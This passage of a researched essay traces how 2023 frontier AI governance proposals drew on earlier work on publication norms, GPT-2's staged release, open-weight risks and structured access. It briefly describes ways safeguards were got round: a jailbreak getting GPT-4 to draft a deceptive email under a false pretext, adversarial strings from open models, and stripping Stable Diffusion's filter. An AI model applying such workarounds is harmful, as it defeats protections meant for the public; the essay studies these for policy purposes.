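# The Pre-2023 Origins of the 2023 Frontier AI Governance Proposals

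## The question, the 2023 proposals and how they are tested

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and proposals that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the risk that these models could seriously harm the public. It was a specialist subject until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* lays out a whole regulatory regime, including who should write safety standards, what developers should report to the government and test before release, and how a regulator might make them comply.

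Seven months is very little time for that. Either much of the regime already existed in earlier papers, or it was assembled quickly from available ideas. The difference matters because company policies and government orders with similar contents followed before the end of the year. An idea drafted in a single spring has not had five years of criticism, which might have corrected its worst faults.

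### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that its developers, or others, can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The trained weights are in effect the product. They are stored in files that can be copied like any others, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

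A company can instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model as an online service. Users send requests and get answers, but never hold the model itself. Much of the 2023 debate depends on this difference. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues record that within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. After that, Meta had no practical way to recall them.

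Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed and easy to confuse with the total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need 10^7 seconds, just under four months, to reach 10^26 operations, which *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests as a possible threshold for regulation.

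Regulators care about compute because, for a given type of model, more training compute usually means a more capable model. Toner and Fist, policy researchers at two Washington think tanks, summarised a series of workshops on frontier regulation in autumn 2023. They write that compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, but they doubt that it is enough on its own, because developers would have a strong incentive to find creative ways of counting it.

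### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

The white paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks with catastrophic effects, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because the paper, in July 2023, did not judge any deployed model to have such capabilities. It judged that the next generation might, and a rule that waits for proof would come after the model. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted rules can deal with it.

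They argue that three problems set these models apart from most other software. They call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but its skill at a particular task can jump. They give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though they acknowledge a dispute over how real the jumps are. New capabilities can also emerge after release. Users discovered that a language model solves many problems better if the request tells it to reason step by step. A follow-up article, *Frontier AI Regulation: Safeguards Amid Rapid Progress* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), dates that discovery to nine months after the research community gained wide access to GPT-3. A developer can therefore test a model in good faith and still miss what it can do.

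The deployment safety problem is that nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably as intended. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Part of the difficulty is that developers cannot see the context of a request. Markus Anderljung, the paper's lead author, gave an example in a July 2023 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A colleague had persuaded GPT-4 to draft a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician by claiming to be a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks, a request that a real researcher might have worded the same way.

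Proliferation is another problem. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, but a finished model is much cheaper to run, so far more people can misuse one than can build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes the weights, when rivals reproduce a result (commonly within one or two years, by the paper's estimate), or when somebody steals the model, which can happen before any release.

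Each problem makes the others worse. Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model with a dangerous capability that its tests missed. By the time the safeguards fail, criminals or hostile governments have copies, and no regulator can reach them. Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and would have come too late. The paper concludes that regulation has to start during development. This is its central step, and it depends on all three problems. If tests reliably found dangerous capabilities, a check at release would prevent much of the harm. If developers could always withdraw a model, they could correct their mistakes afterwards. The risk of theft before release would then be the only remaining reason to regulate development itself.

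The regime itself has three building blocks:

- **Standards.** AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would work out what safe development requires, and legislators could later make the results binding.
- **Regulatory visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers are doing through voluntary or compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
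- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification, through penalties that a supervisory authority could impose, to licences for the highest-risk work.

The paper proposes four initial safety standards that developers would have to meet. First, they would assess a model's risks before release, testing both for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Second, they would bring in outside experts to examine the model, with enough access, money and time to do it properly. Third, they would follow a fixed protocol that ties the assessed risk to how the model is released, ranging from no extra restrictions to no release at all and perhaps deletion. Fourth, they would keep monitoring the model after release, repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly (the paper's example is every three months)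 and changing the safeguards if the results changed. The paper also lists practices expected to mature later, including stronger security and avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

"Frontier AI Regulation" concedes that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a statute. Some of its authors would have preferred to define it by novelty, as any development that pushes past existing capabilities. The paper also raises the concerns that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies and that industry could capture the regulator. Its first page warns that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every claim. The paper is best read as a set of options that a large group could accept. This matters for the proposals' origins because a group of that size tends to choose ideas that many of its members already know.

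### The other main texts of 2023

Several other documents from the same year belong in the comparison. Anderljung and Korinek list most of the official and company texts among them.

- In April Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, who also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including licences, safety testing and incident reporting.
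- In July seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- In September Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies as the first frontier safety policy from any company. OpenAI had a trial version of its own, on "preparedness", by the end of the year.
- On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that obliged developers of the largest models to report their plans, security measures and test results to the federal government.
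- In November 28 governments, China's and the United States' among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, warning of serious and even catastrophic harm.
- In December EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, with a special category for foundation models that pose "systemic risk".

Google and Microsoft also put out policy agendas, and a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed a registry of large models.

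### Prepared or improvised

The case for preparation begins with institutions. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists new groups working on the social effects of AI, among them the Centre for Human-Compatible AI (August 2016), the Partnership on AI (September 2016), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (October 2016) and the AI Now Institute (November 2017). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy in 2023, dates its founding to 2018 and traces its roots to earlier research groups at Oxford and Yale. Belfield described the wider AI community as an epistemic community, political science's term for a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and pursue a common policy project. On this account, such communities have most influence when they get involved early, while the terms of a debate are still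 open. Belfield also expected jumps in language models' abilities to keep raising new policy problems.

By the autumn of 2022 this community had a long list of things governments, companies and funders might do. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. When Muehlhauser published the twelve policy ideas five months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that none of them was original.

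The American political scientist John Kingdon set out a model in 1984 of how this could work, which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises clearly. In Kingdon's model, problems, solutions and politics run in three separate streams, rather than in a sequence where a government notices a problem, officials devise solutions and a minister picks the best. Public attention moves abruptly from one problem to the next, often after a dramatic event, but a workable solution takes years to develop. Ideas circulate in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup", where researchers, officials and lobbyists modify them until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable, a process he called softening. Occasionally the three streams meet and a policy window opens, because people are paying attention to a problem, a solution exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it.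 The window usually closes quickly, so policy entrepreneurs, the people who push a favourite solution, prepare in advance and wait for a problem to which they can attach it.

ChatGPT fits the role of the dramatic event well. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat it that way in applying Kingdon's framework, although their concern is how large technology companies gained from the attention. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a window open and worked hard to use it. But an open window shows only that somebody had a reason to be ready. Cairney and Zahariadis note that some solutions catch on quickly, without years of discussion and refinement, and that people often develop solutions for a different problem from the one they end up serving, so an old idea in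 a new document may have needed substantial adaptation.

The evidence for the improvisation view comes largely from the same people. Rethink Priorities ran its survey because the field lacked clarity about what to aim for, and the 53 candidate goals may reflect that. About two years before his April 2023 post, Muehlhauser had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. In the post itself, he disclaimed originality and added that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail to implement immediately. In the autumn, Toner and Fist judged that no published proposal for frontier regulation was yet "shovel-ready", except measures to improve the government's view of what developers were doing. They thought security rules were the next closest.

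The white paper's sources support the same conclusion. The paper takes its precedents for licensing from aviation, medicines, banking and power generation, and for control of dangerous research from the US rules on handling pathogens. For safety practice, it draws partly on what companies had only just begun to do. Its advice to judge a capability by how much it adds to what people can already do without the model follows the risk assessment that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 that spring. On this view, the paper is a quick and competent assembly of existing material, with the sources given in its footnotes.

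Anderljung's interview with 80,000 Hours supports both the preparation view and the improvisation view. Asked whether the field still lacked a policy agenda ready for use, he answered "much less so than it was in the past", and gave three reasons. The first was that more people now had the job of working out what governments and companies should do, as the preparation view would predict. The second was that the problem had become clearer, since the most capable systems evidently needed huge amounts of compute and only a handful of organisations could build them. The third was that governments and companies had started to act, so the work was increasingly a matter of finding a good version of something they already wanted. This last reason seems much closer to improvisation, or at least to fast reaction. Anderljung was judging the progress of his own field, so his answer may be biased.

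Part of the disagreement is over what "ready" means. A goal on a survey form is much less developed than a draft rule. The preparation view is persuasive for a given mechanism only if the earlier text already specified some of the rule's details, namely whom it would bind, what they would have to do, and how anyone would check. If the earlier text stated only a general goal and these details first appeared in 2023, the improvisation view is more persuasive. The answer may differ for licensing, compute and safety testing, so each mechanism needs its own comparison.

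### Dates and verdicts

An idea counts as earlier if it was public by 31 December 2022. This cut-off falls a month after ChatGPT's release, on the assumption that papers published in that month were mostly drafted before the release. Papers that were drafted before ChatGPT but published in early 2023 are labelled "borderline". The Rethink Priorities survey is borderline because its answers date from October and November 2022, but it was published in March 2023. The bibliography of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates a paper by Anderljung and Julian Hazell on restricting AI capabilities to March 2023, but that paper would count as borderline only with evidence that it was drafted before ChatGPT.

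Three verdicts are possible. *Restated* means that the 2023 text makes the same proposal as an earlier one. *Extended* means that it adds a new duty, a number or legal force to an earlier idea. *New* means that a search found no pre-2023 text containing the proposal. This last verdict is the easiest to overturn, because one forgotten working paper could disprove it.

Protecting model weights from theft is a simple case. In 2021 Muehlhauser suggested some possible layers of defence for high-stakes AI projects, including secure hardware for the weights and background checks on people in certain roles. The April 2023 list proposed that the US government *require* extra-stringent cyber, physical and personnel security for frontier models, both during and after training. This proposal counts as "extended" because it added a legal duty to an existing worry and several existing precautions. It would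 have counted as "restated" if it had only recommended the same precautions to companies.

These verdicts describe texts, and a resemblance between two texts does not show that one influenced the other. Muehlhauser's list gives aviation as a model for reporting AI incidents, but anyone else who looked at aviation could have arrived at the same proposal without reading earlier AI policy work. A missing citation does not show independence either, because Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs try out their ideas in conversation as well as in print. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks 35 people for feedback and input, most of which would not have been cited. Where they survive, shared authors, acknowledgements and dated drafts are better evidence of a connection than similar wording.

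## Publication norms and the case against open release

The 2023 arguments about model weights began as arguments about research papers and code. In the mid-2010s, AI researchers published most of what they found. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, described how staff at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Companies allowed this partly out of self-interest, because publishing builds researchers' reputations and letting them publish helps attract the best ones. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed whether this openness was good for the world.

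His own answer depended on what developers shared and how far ahead one looked. In the short and medium term he expected openness to do more good than harm, even considering cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, because free code and ideas spread useful technology. In the long term he worried about a race. If developers share their code and scientific results freely, rivals stay close together, and around the arrival of very advanced AI the leader may fall behind if it adopts any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance. He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was good whether one cared mainly about people alive now or about all future generations.

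A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) made misuse its main subject. Its 26 authors asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons. They suggested assessing risk before publication in sensitive areas, sharing some results only with organisations that had good security, and offering a capability as a central service without releasing the technical details, an early form of structured access. They presented all of these as questions for further research.

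Brundage and colleagues doubted that limiting the spread of code would fully work, since some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. But they thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. They also warned companies against citing misuse when their real motive for secrecy was commercial.

### The staged release of GPT-2

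OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages during 2019. When it announced the model in February, it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had both worked on the 2018 report, helped write the company's account of the process.

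*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions of GPT-2 tended to write better text and were therefore more likely to help someone produce fake news, impersonate people by email or flood social media with abuse. Each stage of the release gave OpenAI a few months to look for misuse of a weaker model before it released a stronger one. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

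OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by the May release. A few people had posted explicit plans for misuse, but OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It could tell much less about the most skilled groups, such as state-sponsored hackers, because their activities are hard to observe. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

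The partners' results were more concerning. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University selected the most readable news stories that GPT-2 had written and asked people to judge them. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist material and found that it quickly learned the nuances of each ideology.

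OpenAI's best detector offered some hope, identifying text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy in a test where half the samples were machine-generated. Its flags would be less reliable where synthetic text was rarer. If 1% of the posts on a website were synthetic, and the detector erred equally often on genuine and synthetic posts, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be genuine.

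Solaiman and colleagues cite the lack of visible misuse as one reason for going ahead with the full release of GPT-2. The same evidence cannot show whether the delay was necessary, because the model may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or serious misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it.

Critics thought delaying the release of GPT-2 was pointless or even harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, interviewed two of them and set out the main objections. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a model immediately and in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed the tools to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, rebuilt GPT-2 and published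 their copy to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Gokaslan also pointed out that people who discover software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because they believed defenders need to study the attack. As Solaiman and colleagues report, the largest Grover model recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, and Zellers's team took this as a reason to release large generators.

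OpenAI conceded that once it had described GPT-2 and released a small version, motivated people could rebuild the rest, so secrecy would not work for long. But it disagreed that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself. Its best detector used a model that does not generate text, which suggests that defenders may need samples of a generator's writing more than its weights. Shevlane and Dafoe answered the replication argument by saying that one has to consider all the potential attackers. A government may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but many fraudsters and propagandists cannot.

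Another replication of GPT-2 shows the strength and weakness of a voluntary norm. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also rebuilt the model and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision made little difference to the model's availability, because Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs.

### Who gains more from publication

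Both sides had borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", that field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The critics borrowed security researchers' distrust of secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe, who were then at Oxford, doubted that lessons from software would carry over to AI and built a model to test them. It has no equations, but the logic is a subtraction:

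1. Estimate what attackers gain from publication. They gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or got it from one another. They also gain little if they lack the skill, money or further knowledge to use it.
2. Estimate what defenders gain, starting with the same considerations. Defenders benefit more if publication brings more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if people can put it into use at a reasonable cost.
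3. Compare the two gains, and give the difference more weight the more harm the misuse could do.
4. Repeat the comparison for each form of release, such as a basic insight, a detailed paper, code, trained weights or an easy-to-use tool.

The attackers who gain most from publication can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help people who cannot pay for training, especially when training takes a lot of computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Since everyone can say this, they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

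Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find the flaw unaided, while the maker can usually write a patch within weeks that fixes it completely and reaches users automatically. Publication is riskier for locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which would have meant replacing each one by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be closer to locks, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch centrally.

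In one fraud, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. If a laboratory released a voice-cloning program, many fraudsters who could never have written it would be able to run it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adds that phone scammers may already have a routine into which a cloned voice would fit. In the United States, they can also easily fake the number that appears on the victim's phone.

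Defenders seem to gain less. A warning has some value, but people are vulnerable because they recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Automatic detection might require monitoring private calls, which would be expensive and produce many false alarms. The model therefore counts against releasing the program, but less so against publishing a paper without code, because fewer fraudsters could use it.

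An obvious objection is that a company can tell its staff to ring back on a known number before sending money, which costs almost nothing and needs no AI. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for such solutions, and a single company could adopt this one in a day, but getting every company and family to adopt it is much harder. The effect of publication on security therefore depends on how quickly a simple precaution spreads, which cannot be estimated from their model. This is probably why they conclude only that publishing AI research will make security worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so a bad result for security is not by itself a reason to withhold research.

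Since the balance varies with the form of release, a developer needs more options than publishing everything or nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed many in July 2019, sorted by what to release, when, and to whom. A developer could publish a paper without the model, wait until somebody else announced the same technique, or give access only to vetted researchers. Ovadya and Whittlestone favoured thinking about this early because a technique is hard to take away once it has become an easy tool, an effect they call the access ratchet.

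They acknowledged that two harmless pieces of research can become dangerous in combination, that progress often comes in steps too small for anyone to say which one made the research dangerous, and that some groups may ignore an agreement that others keep. To address these problems, they proposed workshops, a shared vocabulary, and funding for expert reviewers and vetting systems.

The Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition, continued this work. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations for responsible publication, covering accidents and other unintended consequences as well as malicious use. When it announced the paper, the Partnership compared AI with biosecurity and cybersecurity, where researchers routinely handle dangerous information. OpenAI had begun working with the coalition on publication norms in June 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues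 report that Salesforce tried an early version of the process when it decided to publish its own language model. Researchers who disagreed with any of this advice could still publish.

### From research papers to model weights

Anderljung and colleagues supported their proliferation problem in 2023 with five examples of how fast AI capabilities had spread.

| Original model | What followed | Approximate time | How it spread |
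|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (realistic faces) | The same model | Immediate | Nvidia released it openly |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | OpenFold | 2 years | Other researchers reproduced it and released their version |
| GPT-3 (text) | Gopher | 7 months | DeepMind trained a better model |
| LLaMA (text) | The same model | 1 week | Users posted the weights online |
| ChatGPT (text) | Alpaca | 3 months | Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on another OpenAI model's answers, for under $600 |

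They acknowledge that these examples are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial. The examples also describe quite different events. Keeping the weights secret would have prevented the StyleGAN release and the LLaMA leak, but it would not have stopped DeepMind, which had the money and staff to train a rival to GPT-3. Alpaca is an in-between case because its makers imitated a closed model cheaply but needed LLaMA's weights to start from.

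StyleGAN had also appeared in the earlier debate, when Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed to websites where anyone could generate a realistic face. Makers of fake accounts no longer had to use photographs of real people, which an image search could trace.

Anderljung and colleagues call open release potentially "an important public good", but suggest that it may be prudent to hold back models with dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe. They compare this to delaying disclosure of a software flaw while the maker prepares a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe had criticised this analogy three years earlier, and their criticism still applies. A software embargo usually ends within weeks because somebody can write the patch, but in 2023 nobody knew how to write one for a model that helps people build weapons, so the wait could last for years.

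Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case against open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published that September. They call a model "open-source" if anyone can freely download its architecture and weights, whatever the licence permits. They accept that open release had probably done more good than harm up to then, and that existing models were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they think some models likely to appear soon will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

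The security part of the argument uses Shevlane and Dafoe's factors almost unchanged and adds evidence about model weights. People could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune a model, unmonitored, to restore a capability that its developer removed. Later safety updates may not help, because they often remove capabilities that some users want, and those users can keep the old version.

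In another case, researchers used open models to produce strings of characters that made models obey harmful requests, including closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues count this against open release, because open models exposed the weaknesses of others. The case also supports open release, because open weights helped the researchers find the flaw, and they could then warn people about it.

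Companies such as Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI continued to release models openly. Supporters argued that openness lets outsiders check a model, speeds up useful work and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues reply that developers can get much of that checking by giving auditors special access, releasing a model in stages or paying people who report safety problems. On control, they note that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, even if they can download one, and that the original developer can adopt improvements that others make.

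This reply seems to address checking better than control. An auditor with special access still depends on the company that grants it, and supporters of open release distrust that dependence. Seger and colleagues recognize this problem and propose public participation, elected oversight boards and government regulation, but these would take years to build, and anyone can download a model today.

The subject of the debate had changed since 2018, most likely because of cost. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-2's weights in 2019, but two students could rebuild the model without them. Few people could afford to rebuild a model like the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 from a paper. Seger and colleagues estimate that it cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

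The proposed remedy also changed. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had told policymakers to avoid impeding research unless the benefits were commensurate, and texts from the next three years mostly addressed researchers. Seger and colleagues expected that some developers would not assess risks voluntarily. They wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, through liability law, licences, fines or other penalties.

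Open release has nevertheless continued, and researchers have put more effort into making it safer. *Beyond Release* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. It also cites 2024 guidance on reducing the risks of open foundation models from Partnership on AI, which had advised on publishing research in 2021. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A licence requirement in the United States would not bind their developers, which is the problem of defectors that Ovadya and Whittlestone described in 2019. As long as that gap lasts, an American company that withholds its weights gives defenders a few months to prepare, which is useful only if they can build a defence.

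Judging by these texts, the security argument against open release is *restated*. Seger and colleagues, who include Ovadya, credit it to Shevlane and Dafoe, reach the same tentative conclusion, and thank Shevlane for comments. Risk assessment before release and staged release are also restated, from 2018 and 2019. The proposal that governments should enforce limits on releasing weights is *extended*, because it gives legal force to what had been a voluntary norm. The preparation view is right about the reasoning, which had been public for more than three years, but much weaker on the rule itself. The earlier papers did not settle which developers a legal limit would bind or who would check them, and Seger and colleagues still wanted work on the costs and legal feasibility of every enforcement option they listed.

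## Structured access to models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model and for what. Staged release barely addressed this question, because anyone could download and alter each version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. Toby Shevlane, who had written about publication with Allan Dafoe, addressed it in January 2022. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that AI researchers were spending too much effort on which information to share or conceal, and should ask how to structure access to the technology.

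### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy its weights, and they can also run them on a suitable computer to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore let others use the model while keeping the weights private.

Shevlane divides the necessary restrictions into two groups. *Use controls* limit who uses the model and for what purpose. The developer can build them into the software or apply them through procedures. A company that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model, for example by retraining it,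 or by building their own version.

Publishing only part of a system does not solve the problem. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online then had the whole system, while the others could not generate any text. Shevlane argues more generally that no amount of "how to" information enables only good uses.

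Structured access is possible on a user's own computer, but difficult. One technique adds weights that do not affect the model's performance unless someone modifies them, in which case performance changes drastically. Another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need this kind of protection because they cannot rely on an internet connection. But the developer cannot see what the user does, and a determined attacker may still recover the model.

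A cloud service gives the developer much more control. The developer can monitor requests, limit their number, offer different tiers of access, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Users could also fine-tune the model through the service, with the developer vetting each proposed change.

### GPT-3 and the commercial motive

Shevlane's main example was the application programming interface (API) through which OpenAI had offered its language model GPT-3 since June 2020. An API lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI (2020) limited access to approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse. According to Shevlane, OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged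 the rest case by case. For example, it would probably approve a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions but reject one that would talk about anything.

Safety was only one of the reasons OpenAI gave for not publishing the model. It listed revenue first, then the difficulty and expense of running such large models, which put them beyond most smaller organisations anyway, and misuse third. The technology site The Next Web, in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it.

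Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), gives a more mixed picture, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. One OpenAI employee recalled that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because the company learned more about its models when more of its staff tried them. Colleagues soon saw a possible product, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment the year before gave them a reason to sell one. Another employee saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Other companies had already sold AI systems through APIs.

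The paper named a practice that companies already followed, and Shevlane acknowledges that the GPT-3 arrangement was partly commercial. GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers will accept restrictions for the sake of safety. Withholding the weights protects the company's income as well as the public, so a company that cared only about income would have done the same. The parts of the proposal that go against a developer's interests are a better test. OpenAI did refuse some uses that would have brought in revenue, but it made those decisions itself.

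The arrangement also depended on GPT-3's size. The model had 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 100 times as much as GPT-2. Two students had rebuilt GPT-2 within months, but most people could not afford to rebuild GPT-3, so anyone who wanted to use it had to accept OpenAI's terms. Shevlane describes this as a moat around the model.

Offering a model through an API can limit its misuse, but it can also show rivals that such a model is worth building. Some OpenAI staff worried that publicity would speed up the race towards more powerful AI, so they announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with what one of them called "a really big, dull paper". Google searches for the model peaked only in late July, when early API users were posting examples of it writing working software.

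### Deeper access for researchers

Shevlane did not want secrecy to shut out safety researchers. A researcher could send the developer a program to analyse the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. In a shorter companion piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane added that developers could let outsiders study copies saved at earlier stages of training, and that governments could require developers to open widely used models to this kind of study.

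Within months, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, set out a more concrete plan. The United States was considering a National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power and data, and the paper proposed that the resource also host models behind an API. Researchers would have easy access to most models but would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. The government might compel access to its own high-stakes models, while private companies would get incentives, perhaps including payment, to provide access to theirs. GovAI made the same case in a formal submission to the US government. It also recommended structured access when Britain reviewed its future computing needs.

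None of this established which kinds of access researchers actually needed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out by analysing 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. They sorted access into five types:

- **Sampling:** sending the model requests and reading the answers, perhaps with the probability it gave to each possible next token.
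- **Fine-tuning:** adjusting the model, perhaps towards a training objective that the researcher supplies.
- **Inspecting:** looking at the weights, or at the internal calculations for a given input.
- **Modifying:** changing those internals, for example by switching off one part to see what it does.
- **Background information:** facts about the training data and methods, or a family of related models to compare.

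Their figures show how little research an ordinary API supported in early 2023. Of the 66 papers, 32 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, 22 used open models, six used an API and six used a combination. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as people want) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside) relied on an API alone. Testing what a model can do was easier through an API, since many tests need only questions and answers. These counts reflect researchers' choices as well as their constraints, but seven of the interviewees, all primarily academics, said that lack of access could decide whether a project went ahead.

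Missing information also caused problems. One researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, but it turned out that the model had never been trained that way.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" offering output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of models, more background information and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat experiments. The most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. The proposal is far more precise than Shevlane's writing, but more cautious in that it leaves out inspecting and modifying a model's internals, which Shevlane had hoped to make possible remotely. Bucknall and Trager considered the methods too immature and the information too sensitive, partly because someone with full access to a model's internal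 calculations can approximate its weights.

### From assessed risk to degree of access

*Frontier AI Regulation* uses structured access for a different purpose. A developer may discover a danger after release, and can tighten the terms of use only if the model has not already spread. Anderljung and colleagues give this as a key reason for staged release and structured access. They want developers to have the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, and advise against using one where a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. Their protocol for matching release to assessed risk gives terms of access for each level:

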